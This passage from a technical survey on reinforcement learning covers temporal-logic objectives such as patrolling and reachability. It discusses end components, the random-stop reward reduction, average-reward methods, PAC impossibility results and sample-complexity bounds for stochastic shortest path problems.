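As in the section on safety, the reduction works because every run ends up in some end component with probability one. For the patrol task, call an end component accepting if it contains the station. An agent that enters one can keep returning to the station forever. As Hahn and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper, the highest probability of success therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which the designer can compute.

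1. Find the maximal end components and keep those that contain the station.
2. Replace each of them with an absorbing goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving.
3. Solve the resulting reachability task.
4. After arrival, let the robot choose at random among the component's permitted actions, which brings it back to the station again and again.

Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section has to visit cell 2 infinitely often. Cell 2 and the wait action form an accepting end component. The agent reaches it from cell 1 with probability 2/3, so the best probability of success is 2/3. If the agent can't wait, cell 2 belongs to no end component and the best probability is 0.

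For persistence in a set $C$, the accepting components are those that lie entirely inside $C$. For other tasks that a finite automaton can recognise, the designer first adds the automaton's state to the environment's state, as with the safety rules in Seaquest.

As with permanent safety, the result is sensitive to small errors in the model. If the designer overlooks a tiny chance at each step that the robot breaks down for good, the true probability of success is 0.

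#### Idling inside the component

The agent earns the arrival reward just by reaching the component. Le and colleagues give an example in which the agent can either stay in its starting state or go to a target state and come straight back. The two states together form an accepting end component, so the agent gets the full reward even if it never visits the target.

To fix this, they prescribe a single action for each state of a smaller accepting component and stop all rewards as soon as the agent deviates. They use average rewards, but the idea carries over to total reward, with +1 for entering the smaller component and −1 for the first deviation. The total then never exceeds the probability of success, and some policy attains the best possible probability. For other policies, the total can still be too low. For example, an agent that keeps going to the target and back but waits one step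 between trips succeeds, yet its total is 0.

### Negative results for average reward

Le and colleagues also prove two negative results about the long-run average. Both assume that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Beyond that, the reward only has to ensure that every policy with the highest average also has the highest probability of success.

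The first result uses the car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes one visit and then stays at home has the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home, because a single trip doesn't change that average. No reward without memory can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows the environment completely.

Total reward without memory also fails on this example. If staying at home has zero reward, the total for $k$ round trips is $k$ times the total for one, so one trip is never better than both none and two. If staying at home has a nonzero reward, the total is the same infinity whether the car makes one trip or none.

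The second result concerns a task that, like the patrol, depends only on what happens infinitely often. The agent must visit at least one of two stations infinitely often, and it has two options.

- It can try to enter the first station, which works with probability $p_1$, and then stay there forever. If it doesn't get in, it never visits a station.
- It can wait outside. At each step it stays there with probability $p_2$, and otherwise it visits the second station and comes back.

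If $p_1=p_2=1$, the first option always succeeds and the second never does, so a step in the first station must earn more reward than a step of waiting. If both probabilities are instead slightly below 1, the averages hardly change and the first option still scores higher, even though it now succeeds only with probability $p_1$ and the second succeeds with probability 1. This proof assumes that the designer fixes the rewards before knowing the probabilities.

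With memory, average reward can express every task that a finite automaton can recognise. Le and colleagues prove this for a reward device that observes the environment's states and the agent's actions. The designer must know the states and actions but not which transitions are possible. The device records the transitions it has seen and looks for accepting components among them. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the prescribed actions in one of these components. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition. The device may need exponentially many memory states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, it needs hardly more states than the automaton for the task.

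The same device also gives a convergent total. Its reward is 0 or 1 and can change only a few times between discoveries of new transitions. Since there are finitely many transitions, the reward eventually stays constant on every run. Replacing the reward with its changes, +1 when it rises and −1 when it falls, gives a total equal to the original reward's long-run average. The oscillation proof still holds, because an agent that patrols in a way the device doesn't prescribe can succeed and have a total of 0.

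The device must read the states themselves. Le and colleagues cite an earlier result by Alur and colleagues that even average rewards can't express every such task if the device reads only labels such as $a$ and $b$. The next section instead adds a small chance of stopping at each visit.

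## Adding a random stop so that recurrence becomes a total reward

A patrol never finishes, so the designer has no final moment at which to reward it. In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues create such a moment by letting each visit to the station end the run with a small probability $1-\zeta$, where $0 < \zeta < 1$, and otherwise continuing the run as before. The run ends in a new absorbing state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering it.

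If a robot keeps returning, its run continues past $n$ visits with probability $\zeta^n$. This shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, so the run ends with probability one. A robot that stops returning after a few visits may never end its run. The random stop therefore turns the patrol into a reachability task whose goal is the end of the run.

Discounting is also equivalent to stopping at random, but that stop can come at any step. Here the run can end only at a visit, so the time between visits doesn't affect the total reward. The policy from the previous section that always succeeds once every ten steps therefore scores 1, while the one that fails altogether in half of its runs scores 0.5.

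### One reward at the end or one per visit

Because the reward comes only when the run stops, a robot that always patrols makes 100 visits on average before it gets any reward when $\zeta=0.99$. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the random stop but give a reward of 1 for every visit, including the one that ends the run.

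To compare the two rewards, let $M$ be the number of visits the robot would make if nothing ended the run, which may be infinite, and let $N$ be the number it actually makes. For $N$ to exceed $n$, $M$ must exceed $n$ and the run must continue after each of the first $n$ visits. So

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P(N>n)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\zeta^n P(M>n)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\zeta}.$$

The expected total is therefore finite for every policy, including one that patrols forever. The run can end only once, and each visit ends it with probability $1-\zeta$, so

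$$P(\text{the run ends})=(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

The factor $1-\zeta$ is the same for all policies, so both rewards rank policies in the same order. (The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper divides by $1-\zeta$ where it should multiply, but the formula is right.)

A third version has no stop. The robot gets 1 for its first visit, $\zeta$ for its second, $\zeta^2$ for its third and so on. Each reward equals the probability that the run would have lasted until that visit, so the expected total is again $\mathbb{E}[N]$. With $\zeta=1/2$, these rewards are twice those in the previous section, which gave $2^{-k}$ for the $k$-th visit. A learning program can use them without counting visits by multiplying the value of everything that follows a visit by $\zeta$.

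### An automaton for other tasks

Hahn and colleagues use a Büchi automaton for tasks that involve more than visits to one place. Some of its transitions are accepting, and a run succeeds if the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The designer again adds the automaton's state to the environment's, and accepting transitions replace visits to the station.

For some tasks the automaton needs a nondeterministic choice. Suppose a robot must eventually stay in its charging room forever. The automaton begins in a waiting state and can move at any time to a second state, where each step in the room is accepting. If the robot leaves the room after this move, no further accepting transition is possible. The agent makes the move by taking an extra action, and it can wait to do so until it is somewhere it can stay.

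An automaton is good for MDPs if an agent that makes the automaton's guesses without seeing the future can still achieve the highest possible probability of success in every MDP. Every task that a finite automaton can recognise has an automaton of this kind. The random stop therefore also covers the 15 patterns on Spot's list that no convergent sum can express.

### When the best total gives the best patrol

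By the main theorem, a finite MDP combined with an automaton of this kind has a threshold $\zeta_0<1$ such that, whenever $\zeta_0\le\zeta<1$, a policy that maximises the total reward also maximises the probability of success. The proof compares only policies that always choose the same action in the same combined state, because no other policy beats the best of these on either the total reward or the probability.

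Below the threshold, the wrong policy can have the highest total reward. Suppose policy A patrols forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never reaches the station, while policy B makes exactly 20 visits and then stops visiting, so it always fails. The run ends with probability 0.6 under A, whatever $\zeta$ is, and with probability $1-\zeta^{20}$ under B.

| $\zeta$ | A, reward on stopping | B, reward on stopping | A, reward per visit | B, reward per visit |
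|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.878 | 6 | 8.78 |
| 0.955 | 0.6 | 0.602 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.182 | 60 | 18.2 |

The ranking switches where $\zeta^{20}=0.4$, which is near 0.955.

The proof of the theorem bounds the advantage that failing runs can have. Let $a$ be a policy's probability of success and $p$ its probability of ending the run. In a finite Markov chain, every run eventually enters a set of recurrent states. If this set contains an accepting transition, the run succeeds, and the random stop ends it with probability one. If not, the run can end only through the accepting transitions it made on the way. With $k$ of them, this happens with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$. If $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions on the way, then

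$$a\;\le\;p\;\le\;a+(1-\zeta)f.$$

We are comparing finitely many policies. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the highest probability of success and the next highest, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f$. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}<\delta$, the reward from failing runs is too small to make up the gap, so the policy with the highest total has the highest probability of success. For A and B this condition requires $\zeta>0.97$, which is somewhat higher than necessary.

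If some policy is certain to succeed, any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works, because the run ends with probability $1-\mathbb{E}[\zeta^M]$, which equals 1 only if the robot makes infinitely many visits with probability one.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

The threshold depends on $f_{\max}$ and $\delta$, which both depend on the environment. If policy B makes 2,000 visits instead of 20, $\zeta$ must exceed 0.9995. If B makes 20 visits but A succeeds with probability only 0.001, $\zeta$ must exceed 0.99995.

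Small environments can also need a $\zeta$ very close to 1. Suppose policy C patrols constantly, but after each visit that doesn't end the run, the robot breaks down for good with probability $q$. It is certain to break down eventually, so its probability of success is 0. Its run ends with probability

$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta(1-q)}.$$

With $q$ equal to one in a million and $\zeta=0.99$, this is 0.9999. C ranks below A only if $1-\zeta$ is below about 1.5 millionths. At that threshold, a robot that never breaks down would make about 670,000 visits on average before the run ends. A designer who doesn't know the smallest breakdown probability can't tell whether a given $\zeta$ is large enough.

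Many designers would prefer C to A, though. The random stop is equivalent to giving the robot a secret quota of visits, drawn at random with mean $1/(1-\zeta)$, and a reward of 1 if it meets the quota. With $\zeta=0.99$ the quota is 100 visits on average, and C meets it almost every time. A value of $\zeta$ that is too low for the theorem may therefore be a reasonable specification for a robot with a limited service life.

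Even when every $\zeta$ works in theory, a learning program can choose wrongly if $\zeta$ is low. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tests from the 2018 paper, the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but leads to a place with none, while the second has none along it but leads to a place where they recur forever. The second chain always has the higher value, but for low $\zeta$ the values are so close that the program treated them as tied, chose at random and succeeded half the time. As $\zeta$ rose, the program's success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimated value of the first chain fell to its true success probability of 0 only at $\zeta=0.9999$.

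Acting and idling can also have exactly the same value, as with any arrival reward. Hahn and colleagues' program therefore chooses at random among all the actions with the highest value.

If the agent has a second objective, the designer must choose two parameters. Hahn and colleagues (2023) combine recurrence with a discounted reward and express both as one total reward. A weight $f$ sets the importance of recurrence and must be large enough for the environment. How close $\zeta$ must be to 1 can then depend on $f$.

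### The experiments of 2020

The reward per visit was meant to speed up learning by giving the agent earlier feedback. Hahn, Perez and colleagues tested this in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* on 11 benchmarks, including grid worlds, a traffic network and two frozen lakes. The environments had 4 to 130 states, or up to 462 once combined with the automaton. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from sampled steps.

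They compared four rewards. Three were described above: 1 on stopping, 1 per accepting transition with a random stop, and shrinking rewards without a stop. The fourth was 1 per accepting transition, with neither a stop nor shrinking. All four used an ordinary discount factor of 0.99999, because Q-learning can fail without one.

For each benchmark and reward, Hahn and colleagues tried many settings of $\zeta$, the learning rate and other parameters, for a total of 207,900 runs. They first kept the settings whose learned value for the starting state was within 5% of the highest learned value. A designer can apply this test without knowing the environment. They then used a verification program, given a full model of the environment, to check whether the learned policies' probability of success was within 1% of the best possible.

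For three of the benchmarks, the table gives the learning time in seconds of the fastest setting that passed both tests. The last column gives the number of benchmarks on which the fastest setting to pass the first test failed the second.

| Reward | 5-by-5 grid | Grid with random wind | Large frozen lake | Fastest setting failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on stopping | 1.56 | 52.28 | 0.94 | 6 of 11 |
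| 1 per transition, random stop | 7.34 | 56.57 | 8.98 | 7 of 11 |
| Shrinking rewards | 0.46 | 4.28 | 2.08 | 2 of 11 |
| 1 per transition, no stop | 20.69 | 67.55 | 25.34 | 0 of 11 |

The reward per transition is more frequent, but with a random stop it led to slower learning than the reward on stopping on ten benchmarks and equally fast learning on the eleventh. Hahn and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the reward's high variance. At $\zeta=0.99$, a robot that always patrols collects 100 on average, but the standard deviation is 99.5, because the run may end after the first visit or the five-hundredth. Q-learning tends to overestimate values when rewards are noisy, and with this reward some of its estimates were about 3.5 times too high. The first test then favoured the settings with the worst overestimates.

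The shrinking rewards have less variance because they don't depend on a random stop. Policy B, for example, always collects 18.2 at $\zeta=0.99$, while with the reward on stopping it collects 1 in 18% of runs and 0 in the rest. This explains why the first test was more reliable for the shrinking rewards. Learning took a similar amount of time overall with both methods, though the shrinking rewards were faster on four benchmarks and slower on seven. However, they require a learning program that supports a discount that changes from step to step.

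The zero in the last row is misleading. In one benchmark, the agent can choose between a policy that takes an accepting transition at every step with probability 0.9 and one that takes an accepting transition at every other step with certainty. Without a stop, the first policy has the higher reward. The agent learned the second policy, which is the right one, only because Q-learning hadn't converged.

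These results come from one learning algorithm on small problems, with three runs per setting. Hahn and colleagues say they don't know whether other algorithms would make better use of the frequent reward.

### Average reward for an agent that never restarts

An agent that learns with a random stop must be reset to the start after each run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) instead considers an agent that learns from a single continuous run, without resets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and maximises its long-run average reward.

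The previous section showed that averages favour frequent visits over reliable ones. Kazemi and colleagues exclude this conflict with assumptions.

- The environment is communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The automaton is good for MDPs.
- The task is an absolute liveness property. Some run satisfies it, and putting any finite sequence of steps in front of a successful run gives another successful run.

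Patrolling, persistence and reaching a goal are absolute liveness properties. Staying safe is not, because one bad step at the start violates it whatever happens later. Under these assumptions, the best probability of success is either 0 or 1, since an agent that can succeed at all can always try again. Policy A cannot exist in a communicating environment, because its failures are permanent.

The automaton can still get stuck when the environment doesn't. Suppose the task is to stay forever either inside or outside a room. Once the automaton is committed to "inside", it can't switch to "outside". Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state, at a penalty. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, any stationary policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of success.

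A large penalty gives a negative average reward to any stationary policy that keeps resetting, so an optimal policy eventually stops resetting. If its average reward is positive, that average must be the same in every set of recurrent states where the agent can end up, because otherwise the agent could move to a better set. Every such set then contains an accepting transition, so the agent succeeds with probability one. If the best average reward is 0, no policy can succeed.

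The penalty in this method also depends on the environment. It must be larger when resets are rarer, because a rare penalty hardly affects an average. In the tests, a penalty of 1 was enough for most benchmarks, but one needed 150. The restriction to stationary policies matters too. If the task is to stay in a room forever, an agent without this restriction could stay for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, and so on. It would fail the task, but its average would be as high as if it had stayed forever.

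Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the random stop and with a related discounting method. They drew 200 parameter settings per method and benchmark and trained for 10 million steps without restarts. On many benchmarks the older methods failed with every setting, whereas the average-reward method succeeded with some settings on all of them. The lack of restarts made this a hard test for the older methods, which were designed for repeated runs. When Kazemi and colleagues allowed those methods restarts and tuned all parameters by hand, the average-reward method was faster than the random stop on four of ten benchmarks, slower on five and equal on one.

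They also show how to pursue a second goal, such as collecting as much of another reward as possible while still patrolling. At each step, the agent has a small probability $\beta$ of entering a phase of reduced reward that lasts until its next accepting transition. If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the best policy patrols with the highest possible probability and comes as close as desired to the best average of the other reward.

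### Why the impossibility proof still stands

The random stop gives an undiscounted total reward that always converges. This doesn't contradict the previous section's proof that no convergent sum expresses recurrence, because that proof rules out a single reward that works in every environment, while the theorem allows $\zeta$ to depend on the environment. For any fixed $\zeta$, there is an environment where the wrong policy earns more reward. At $\zeta=0.99$, a policy that makes 92 visits and then stops visiting already earns more than policy A.

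The designer has also changed the environment by adding a way for the run to end, but this change isn't needed to avoid the contradiction, because the shrinking rewards give the same expected totals in the original environment. Multiplied by $1-\zeta$, these rewards add up to 1 on every successful run, as the proof requires, but to $1-\zeta^n$ on a failing run with $n$ visits, where the proof requires 0.

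As $\zeta$ approaches 1, that number approaches 0, and each policy's total approaches its probability of success. But no reward achieves the limit. At $\zeta=1$ the run never ends, so the reward on stopping is always 0, while the reward per visit adds up to infinity on every successful run. The order of the limits matters because, for a fixed $\zeta$, a long enough patrol is almost certain to end the run, whereas for a fixed number of steps, a $\zeta$ close enough to 1 makes it almost certain that the run hasn't ended.

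The random stop reduces what the designer has to know. The method in the previous section required finding every end component that contains the station, and therefore knowing which transitions are possible. Now an upper bound on $f_{\max}$ and a lower bound on $\delta$ are enough to choose a $\zeta$ that works.

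## Learning undiscounted tasks from experience

Choosing $\zeta$ for a random stop requires some knowledge of the environment. An agent that starts with none has to estimate the transition probabilities from the steps it observes. For undiscounted tasks, a tiny error in these estimates can reverse the answer.

Suppose an agent wants to get into a room. It can push a jammed door, which opens with unknown probability $p$ on each push and otherwise stays shut. Or it can climb through a window, which gets it in with probability 1/2 and otherwise drops it into a pit. If $p$ is positive, an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets in with probability one, even if $p$ is one in a billion. If $p=0$, it never gets in, and the window is better.

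Suppose 1,000 pushes have all failed. If $p$ were 0.01, the probability of this would be about 0.00004, so the agent can rule that value out. If $p$ were 0.0001, the probability would be 0.905, so the agent can't tell 0.0001 from 0, and the task depends only on whether $p$ is zero.

Discounting removes the jump, because the value of pushing becomes $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which falls smoothly to 0 as $p$ does. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.0001$, the value is 0.0099, so an agent that mistakes this $p$ for 0 loses very little.

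### No sample size is large enough

The usual standard for a learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. After $N$ samples, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses two environments to show why no learner can meet this standard for reachability. In both, the agent leaves its starting state with probability $p$ at each step, whichever of two actions it takes. In the first, leaving by action 1 leads to the goal and leaving by action 2 leads to a pit. In the second, the outcomes are swapped.

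For any policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the agent leaves at the same rate in both and each exit that succeeds in one fails in the other. The best policy in each environment succeeds with probability one, so if $\varepsilon<1/2$, no policy is good enough in both. A learner that has seen no exit can't tell which environment it is in. In at least one of them, it therefore fails with probability at least

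$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N.$$

With a million samples and $p$ equal to one in a hundred million, this is 0.495. A larger $N$ doesn't help, because there is always a smaller $p$. A generative model, which is a simulator that lets the learner sample any action in any state, doesn't help either.

Avoiding the pit is just as hard in these two environments. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every task in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas combine conditions with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that a PAC guarantee is possible exactly when one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run succeeds. The tasks that meet this condition form a much smaller class than those with convergent sums. For example, visiting a petrol station exactly once has a convergent sum but no PAC guarantee. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues published a similar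 theorem, which Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their own.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Yang and colleagues also sort earlier methods by how they avoid this result. Some work only for tasks with a fixed deadline. Some give a confidence interval for the success probability, but in the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1. Others change the objective, as discounting and the random stop do, or make assumptions about the environment.

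One such assumption is a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every transition probability that isn't zero. If an action can lead to a certain state, the learner then misses this transition in $n$ samples with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are at most $S^2A$ transitions, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(S^2A/\delta)}{p_{\min}}$$

samples of each action in each state reveal all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 states, 2 actions, $p_{\min}=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 9,900 samples. The learner then knows which states can reach the goal, and so whether $p$ is zero in the door example.

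The learner still has to estimate the transition probabilities themselves. In a Markov chain with $m$ non-goal states from which the goal can be reached, the probability of reaching it is a ratio of two sums of positive terms, and each term is a product of $m$ transition probabilities. If every estimate is within a fraction $\eta$ of the true probability, the ratio is off by a factor of at most $((1+\eta)/(1-\eta))^m$. With $m=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, the error is at most about 2%. But estimating a probability of 0.001 this precisely takes on the order of a billion samples.

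### Why step costs help

Suppose the agent in the door example has a detour instead of the window. The detour always reaches the room in 50 steps, and every step and every push gives a reward of $-1$. Pushing until the door opens then gives an average total reward of $-1/p$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0 and is $-\infty$ at $p = 0$, so there is no longer a jump between a tiny $p$ and $p = 0$.

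The agent only needs to know whether $p$ is above 0.02, and a mistake near that value does little harm. If $p=0.021$, for example, pushing costs 47.6 on average, while the detour costs 50. Even without knowing $p$, the agent can keep its total cost to at most 100 by pushing up to 50 times and taking the detour if none of the pushes work.

If a push costs only 0.001, the door is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 0.00002, and the agent may need tens of thousands of pushes to see it open once. If a push has zero cost, the threshold is 0 and the original difficulty returns. In general, let $B_\star$ be the highest optimal cost from any starting state and $c_{\min}$ the lowest cost of any step. An optimal policy takes at most $B_\star/c_{\min}$ steps on average, and this ratio determines how long the learner may have to watch.

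### Regret

Regret measures how much a learner pays for its ignorance. Over $K$ episodes that all start in $s_0$, it is

$$R_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\text{cost of episode }k)\;-\;K\hat J(s_0),$$

where $\hat J$ is the optimal cost over proper policies. If an episode never ends, the regret is infinite.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gave an algorithm whose regret over $K$ episodes is, with high probability, at most on the order of $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. With four times as many episodes, this bound roughly doubles, so the bound on the average excess cost per episode roughly halves. An earlier algorithm by Tarbouriech and colleagues had a bound proportional to $\sqrt{K/c_{\min}}$.

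The algorithm is optimistic. It keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and follows the policy that would be best if the most favourable values were true. The agent keeps pushing the jammed door as long as a $p$ above 0.02 is plausible, and takes the detour once enough failures have made such a value implausible.

The optimistic policy may be improper in the real environment, so an agent that keeps it for a whole episode might never reach the goal. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent therefore computes a new policy whenever it is about to take an action it has tried too few times in that state. Once it has tried every action often enough, the optimistic policy is proper with high probability.

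Cohen and colleagues also proved that there is an environment where any learner's expected regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{1024}B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$, even if every step costs 1. This left a factor of $\sqrt S$ between the two bounds. According to *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022), there were by then algorithms with minimax-optimal regret, meaning that they match the best possible worst-case rate. These algorithms don't need to know in advance the optimal policy's cost or how long it takes to reach the goal.

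#### Steps that cost nothing

If some steps have zero cost, Cohen and colleagues raise every step cost below a small positive constant $\nu$ to $\nu$ while the algorithm learns. Planners with a known model also assign a small cost to zero-cost steps.

This has two effects on the regret. If the best proper policy takes at most $T_\star$ steps on average, it now looks up to $\nu T_\star$ more expensive, which adds up to $\nu T_\star K$ over $K$ episodes. The regret bound for positive costs also has a second term,

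$$\sqrt{B_\star^3S^4A^2/c_{\min}},$$

in which $\nu$ replaces $c_{\min}$. With $\nu=S^2A/K$, the first effect is $T_\star S^2A$, which doesn't grow with $K$, and the second term becomes $B_\star^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. The regret therefore still grows like $\sqrt K$. Tarbouriech and colleagues had only reached $K^{2/3}$ for free steps, because in their bound $1/c_{\min}$ multiplied a term that grows with $K$.

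### How many samples a good policy takes

An algorithm with low regret doesn't necessarily produce a good policy. It may switch policies several times within an episode, and none of them has to be proper. Someone who wants to train an agent and then deploy it needs a PAC guarantee instead.

Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) gave the first such guarantee in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*. The paper was posted in April 2026, but the work is older. Chen and colleagues cited it in 2022 as a 2021 paper and answered a question it leaves open.

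Let $\eta$ be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities of any action, and let $V$ be a policy's highest expected cost in the learned model. If $\eta$ is small enough, Tarbouriech and colleagues show that the policy is also proper in the real environment and that its true cost differs from the estimate by at most

$$\frac{7\eta V^2}{c_{\min}}.$$

The bound has this form because each step adds an error of up to about $\eta V$ and the policy takes at most $V/c_{\min}$ steps on average. The paper states the condition on $\eta$ as $\eta V\le 2c_{\min}$, but the proof needs $\eta V\le c_{\min}/2$. Suppose the learned model gives the door a 0.01 chance of opening when the true chance is 0. Then $\eta=0.02$ and $V=100$, so a policy of pushing the door forever satisfies the printed condition.

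Their algorithm doesn't need to know $B_\star$. It guesses 1, takes as many samples as that guess requires, and computes optimistic costs. If these exceed the guess, it doubles the guess and repeats. For small $\varepsilon$, the total number of samples is at most on the order of

$$\frac{B_\star^3\,\Gamma SA}{c_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead. Tarbouriech and colleagues could prove a lower bound only for unit costs, $B_\star^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, which they took over from discounted problems. They suspected that the minimum cost matters too but couldn't prove it.

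Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound of $B_\star^3SA/(c_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ samples and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. Consider an action that has cost $c_{\min}$ and reaches the goal with probability $c_{\min}/B_\star$, for an average total cost of $B_\star$. To estimate this total to within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $B_\star^2/\varepsilon^2$ arrivals at the goal, and each arrival takes $B_\star/c_{\min}$ samples on average. The learner may have to do this for every action in every state. It needs these samples even if the optimal policy is fast and never uses a low-cost action, because it has to rule out that one of the slow, low-cost actions is better.

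#### When learning is impossible

As $c_{\min}$ approaches 0, the lower bound becomes infinite, and Chen and colleagues give an example where no finite number of samples is enough. The agent can wait at no cost or go to the goal at a cost of 1/2. Suppose that waiting has left the agent in the same state in all $n$ samples. Waiting might still lead to the goal with a probability far below $1/n$, in which case its total cost is 0. Or it might lead, just as rarely, to a state from which reaching the goal costs 1. Whichever action the learner recommends, its total cost is 1/2 above the optimum in one of these environments.

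The regret is still finite, because the learner loses nothing by waiting and never has to commit to a policy. But Chen and colleagues prove that without prior knowledge, the worst-case regret must depend on how many steps the optimal policy takes.

A time limit makes the PAC problem solvable again. Tarbouriech and colleagues compare the learned policy only with policies whose expected time to the goal, from every state, is at most $\theta$ times the shortest possible. Let $D$ be the largest of these shortest expected times over all states. If the algorithm raises every cost below $\nu=\varepsilon/(2\theta D)$ to $\nu$, it adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected total cost of any of these policies. Replacing $c_{\min}$ with $\nu$ then gives a sample bound that grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$. Chen and colleagues improved this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for policies with a fixed limit on their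 expected time.

All these sample bounds assume a generative model. A learner that must run whole episodes may need exponentially many samples in $B_\star$ or $S$. Chen and colleagues show that learning becomes efficient again if the agent can go straight to the goal from any state for a fixed penalty, like the option of giving up in the section on dead ends.

### What recent algorithms assume about improper policies

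Three recent papers differ in how they treat improper policies. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2025) studies actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates costs and an actor adjusts the policy. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) analyses natural policy gradient, which underlies many practical training algorithms. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) computes the probability that each policy is the best, given the data.

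| Work | Improper policies | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guin and Bhatnagar | none may exist | sampled steps | convergence with probability one, without a rate |
| Nanda and Chen | none may exist | exact action values | error shrinks geometrically |
| Ho and colleagues | allowed if each has infinite cost from some state | sampled rewards, and the next-state probabilities of each sampled action | formula for the probability distribution of the optimal action values |

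A learner can't verify the first two papers' assumption from data. Whether pushing the door forever is a proper policy depends on whether $p$ is positive, and the learner can't determine that from any finite number of pushes. The designer has to know from the task's structure that the assumption holds, for example because a battery eventually runs out.

Guin and Bhatnagar prove convergence both for tables with one entry per state and for the approximate values that large problems need. Their tabular method resembles policy iteration if the critic learns faster than the actor, and value iteration if the actor learns faster. They write that their results can be extended to problems where improper policies exist but have infinite cost. This is plausible for the tabular method because the algorithm limits the actor's parameters to a fixed range. Every action therefore keeps a positive probability,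 and any such policy is proper if a proper policy exists.

Natural policy gradient chooses actions at random, favouring those whose average value over past rounds is high, so Nanda and Chen treat it as a smoothed form of policy iteration. If the slowest policy takes at most $H$ steps on average, their suggested step sizes multiply the bound on the error by $1-1/(2H)$ each round. With $H=20$, the bound halves about every 27 rounds. If improper policies exist but have infinite cost, and the first policy is proper, Nanda and Chen still prove that no round makes the policy worse, but they don't prove how fast it improves. Their rate assumes exact action values, so it doesn't account for errors from learning from samples.

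They compare their rate with that of Lee and Ryu, who proved that the error of the same method shrinks like $1/k$ after $k$ rounds with a constant step size. Lee and Ryu require totals to be finite, which excludes improper policies when every step has a cost but allows them with arrival rewards. Policy gradient methods weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Lee and Ryu count only visits to transient states, and the expected number of these visits is finite.

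#### Improper policies in a Bayesian learner

Ho and colleagues start with a prior distribution over the optimal action values and use the Bellman equation to update it. When rewards have no noise, each observed reward gives an equation that the values must satisfy exactly. Sampling from the resulting distribution is difficult, so they allow small errors. A tolerance sets how quickly the probability falls as the error grows.

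This can favour improper policies. In their example, the agent can stay where it is or go to the goal, each with a reward of −1. The correct values are −2 for staying and −1 for going. Suppose the learner believes that staying is better and has value $x$. The Bellman equation for staying is then $x=-1+x$, which is off by 1 for every $x$. Since the error doesn't grow with $x$, apart from the prior, absurdly high values for staying are as plausible as low ones.

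With a tolerance of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 10, staying has an almost 80% probability of being optimal, even after the learner has tried both actions. With a tolerance of 0.01, the probability is practically zero.

#### An experiment on Deep Sea

Ho and colleagues tested their method on Deep Sea, a benchmark for exploration in which the agent descends a triangular grid, moving left or right at each step. At depth 5, each move left earns 0.03 and each move right earns −0.03. Five moves right earn an extra reward of 1, for a total of 0.85. An agent that always moves left gets 0.15, and one that turns left only at the last step gets −0.09, so the agent has no sign that moving right is worthwhile until it has made all five moves.

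At the start of each episode, the agent sampled a policy according to how likely the learner considered it to be optimal. Ho and colleagues compared their method with three Bayesian methods that plug fixed estimates from the previous episode into the Bellman equation. They ran 100 episodes and averaged the results over 10 independent runs.

Their method had lower regret than the other three at tolerances of 0.01 and 0.1, but one of the others did better at 0.02. All four failed at 0.5 and above because the tolerance was too large compared with the rewards. Every move in this version descends one row, so every policy is proper, and the results don't show how well the method works when some policies are improper.

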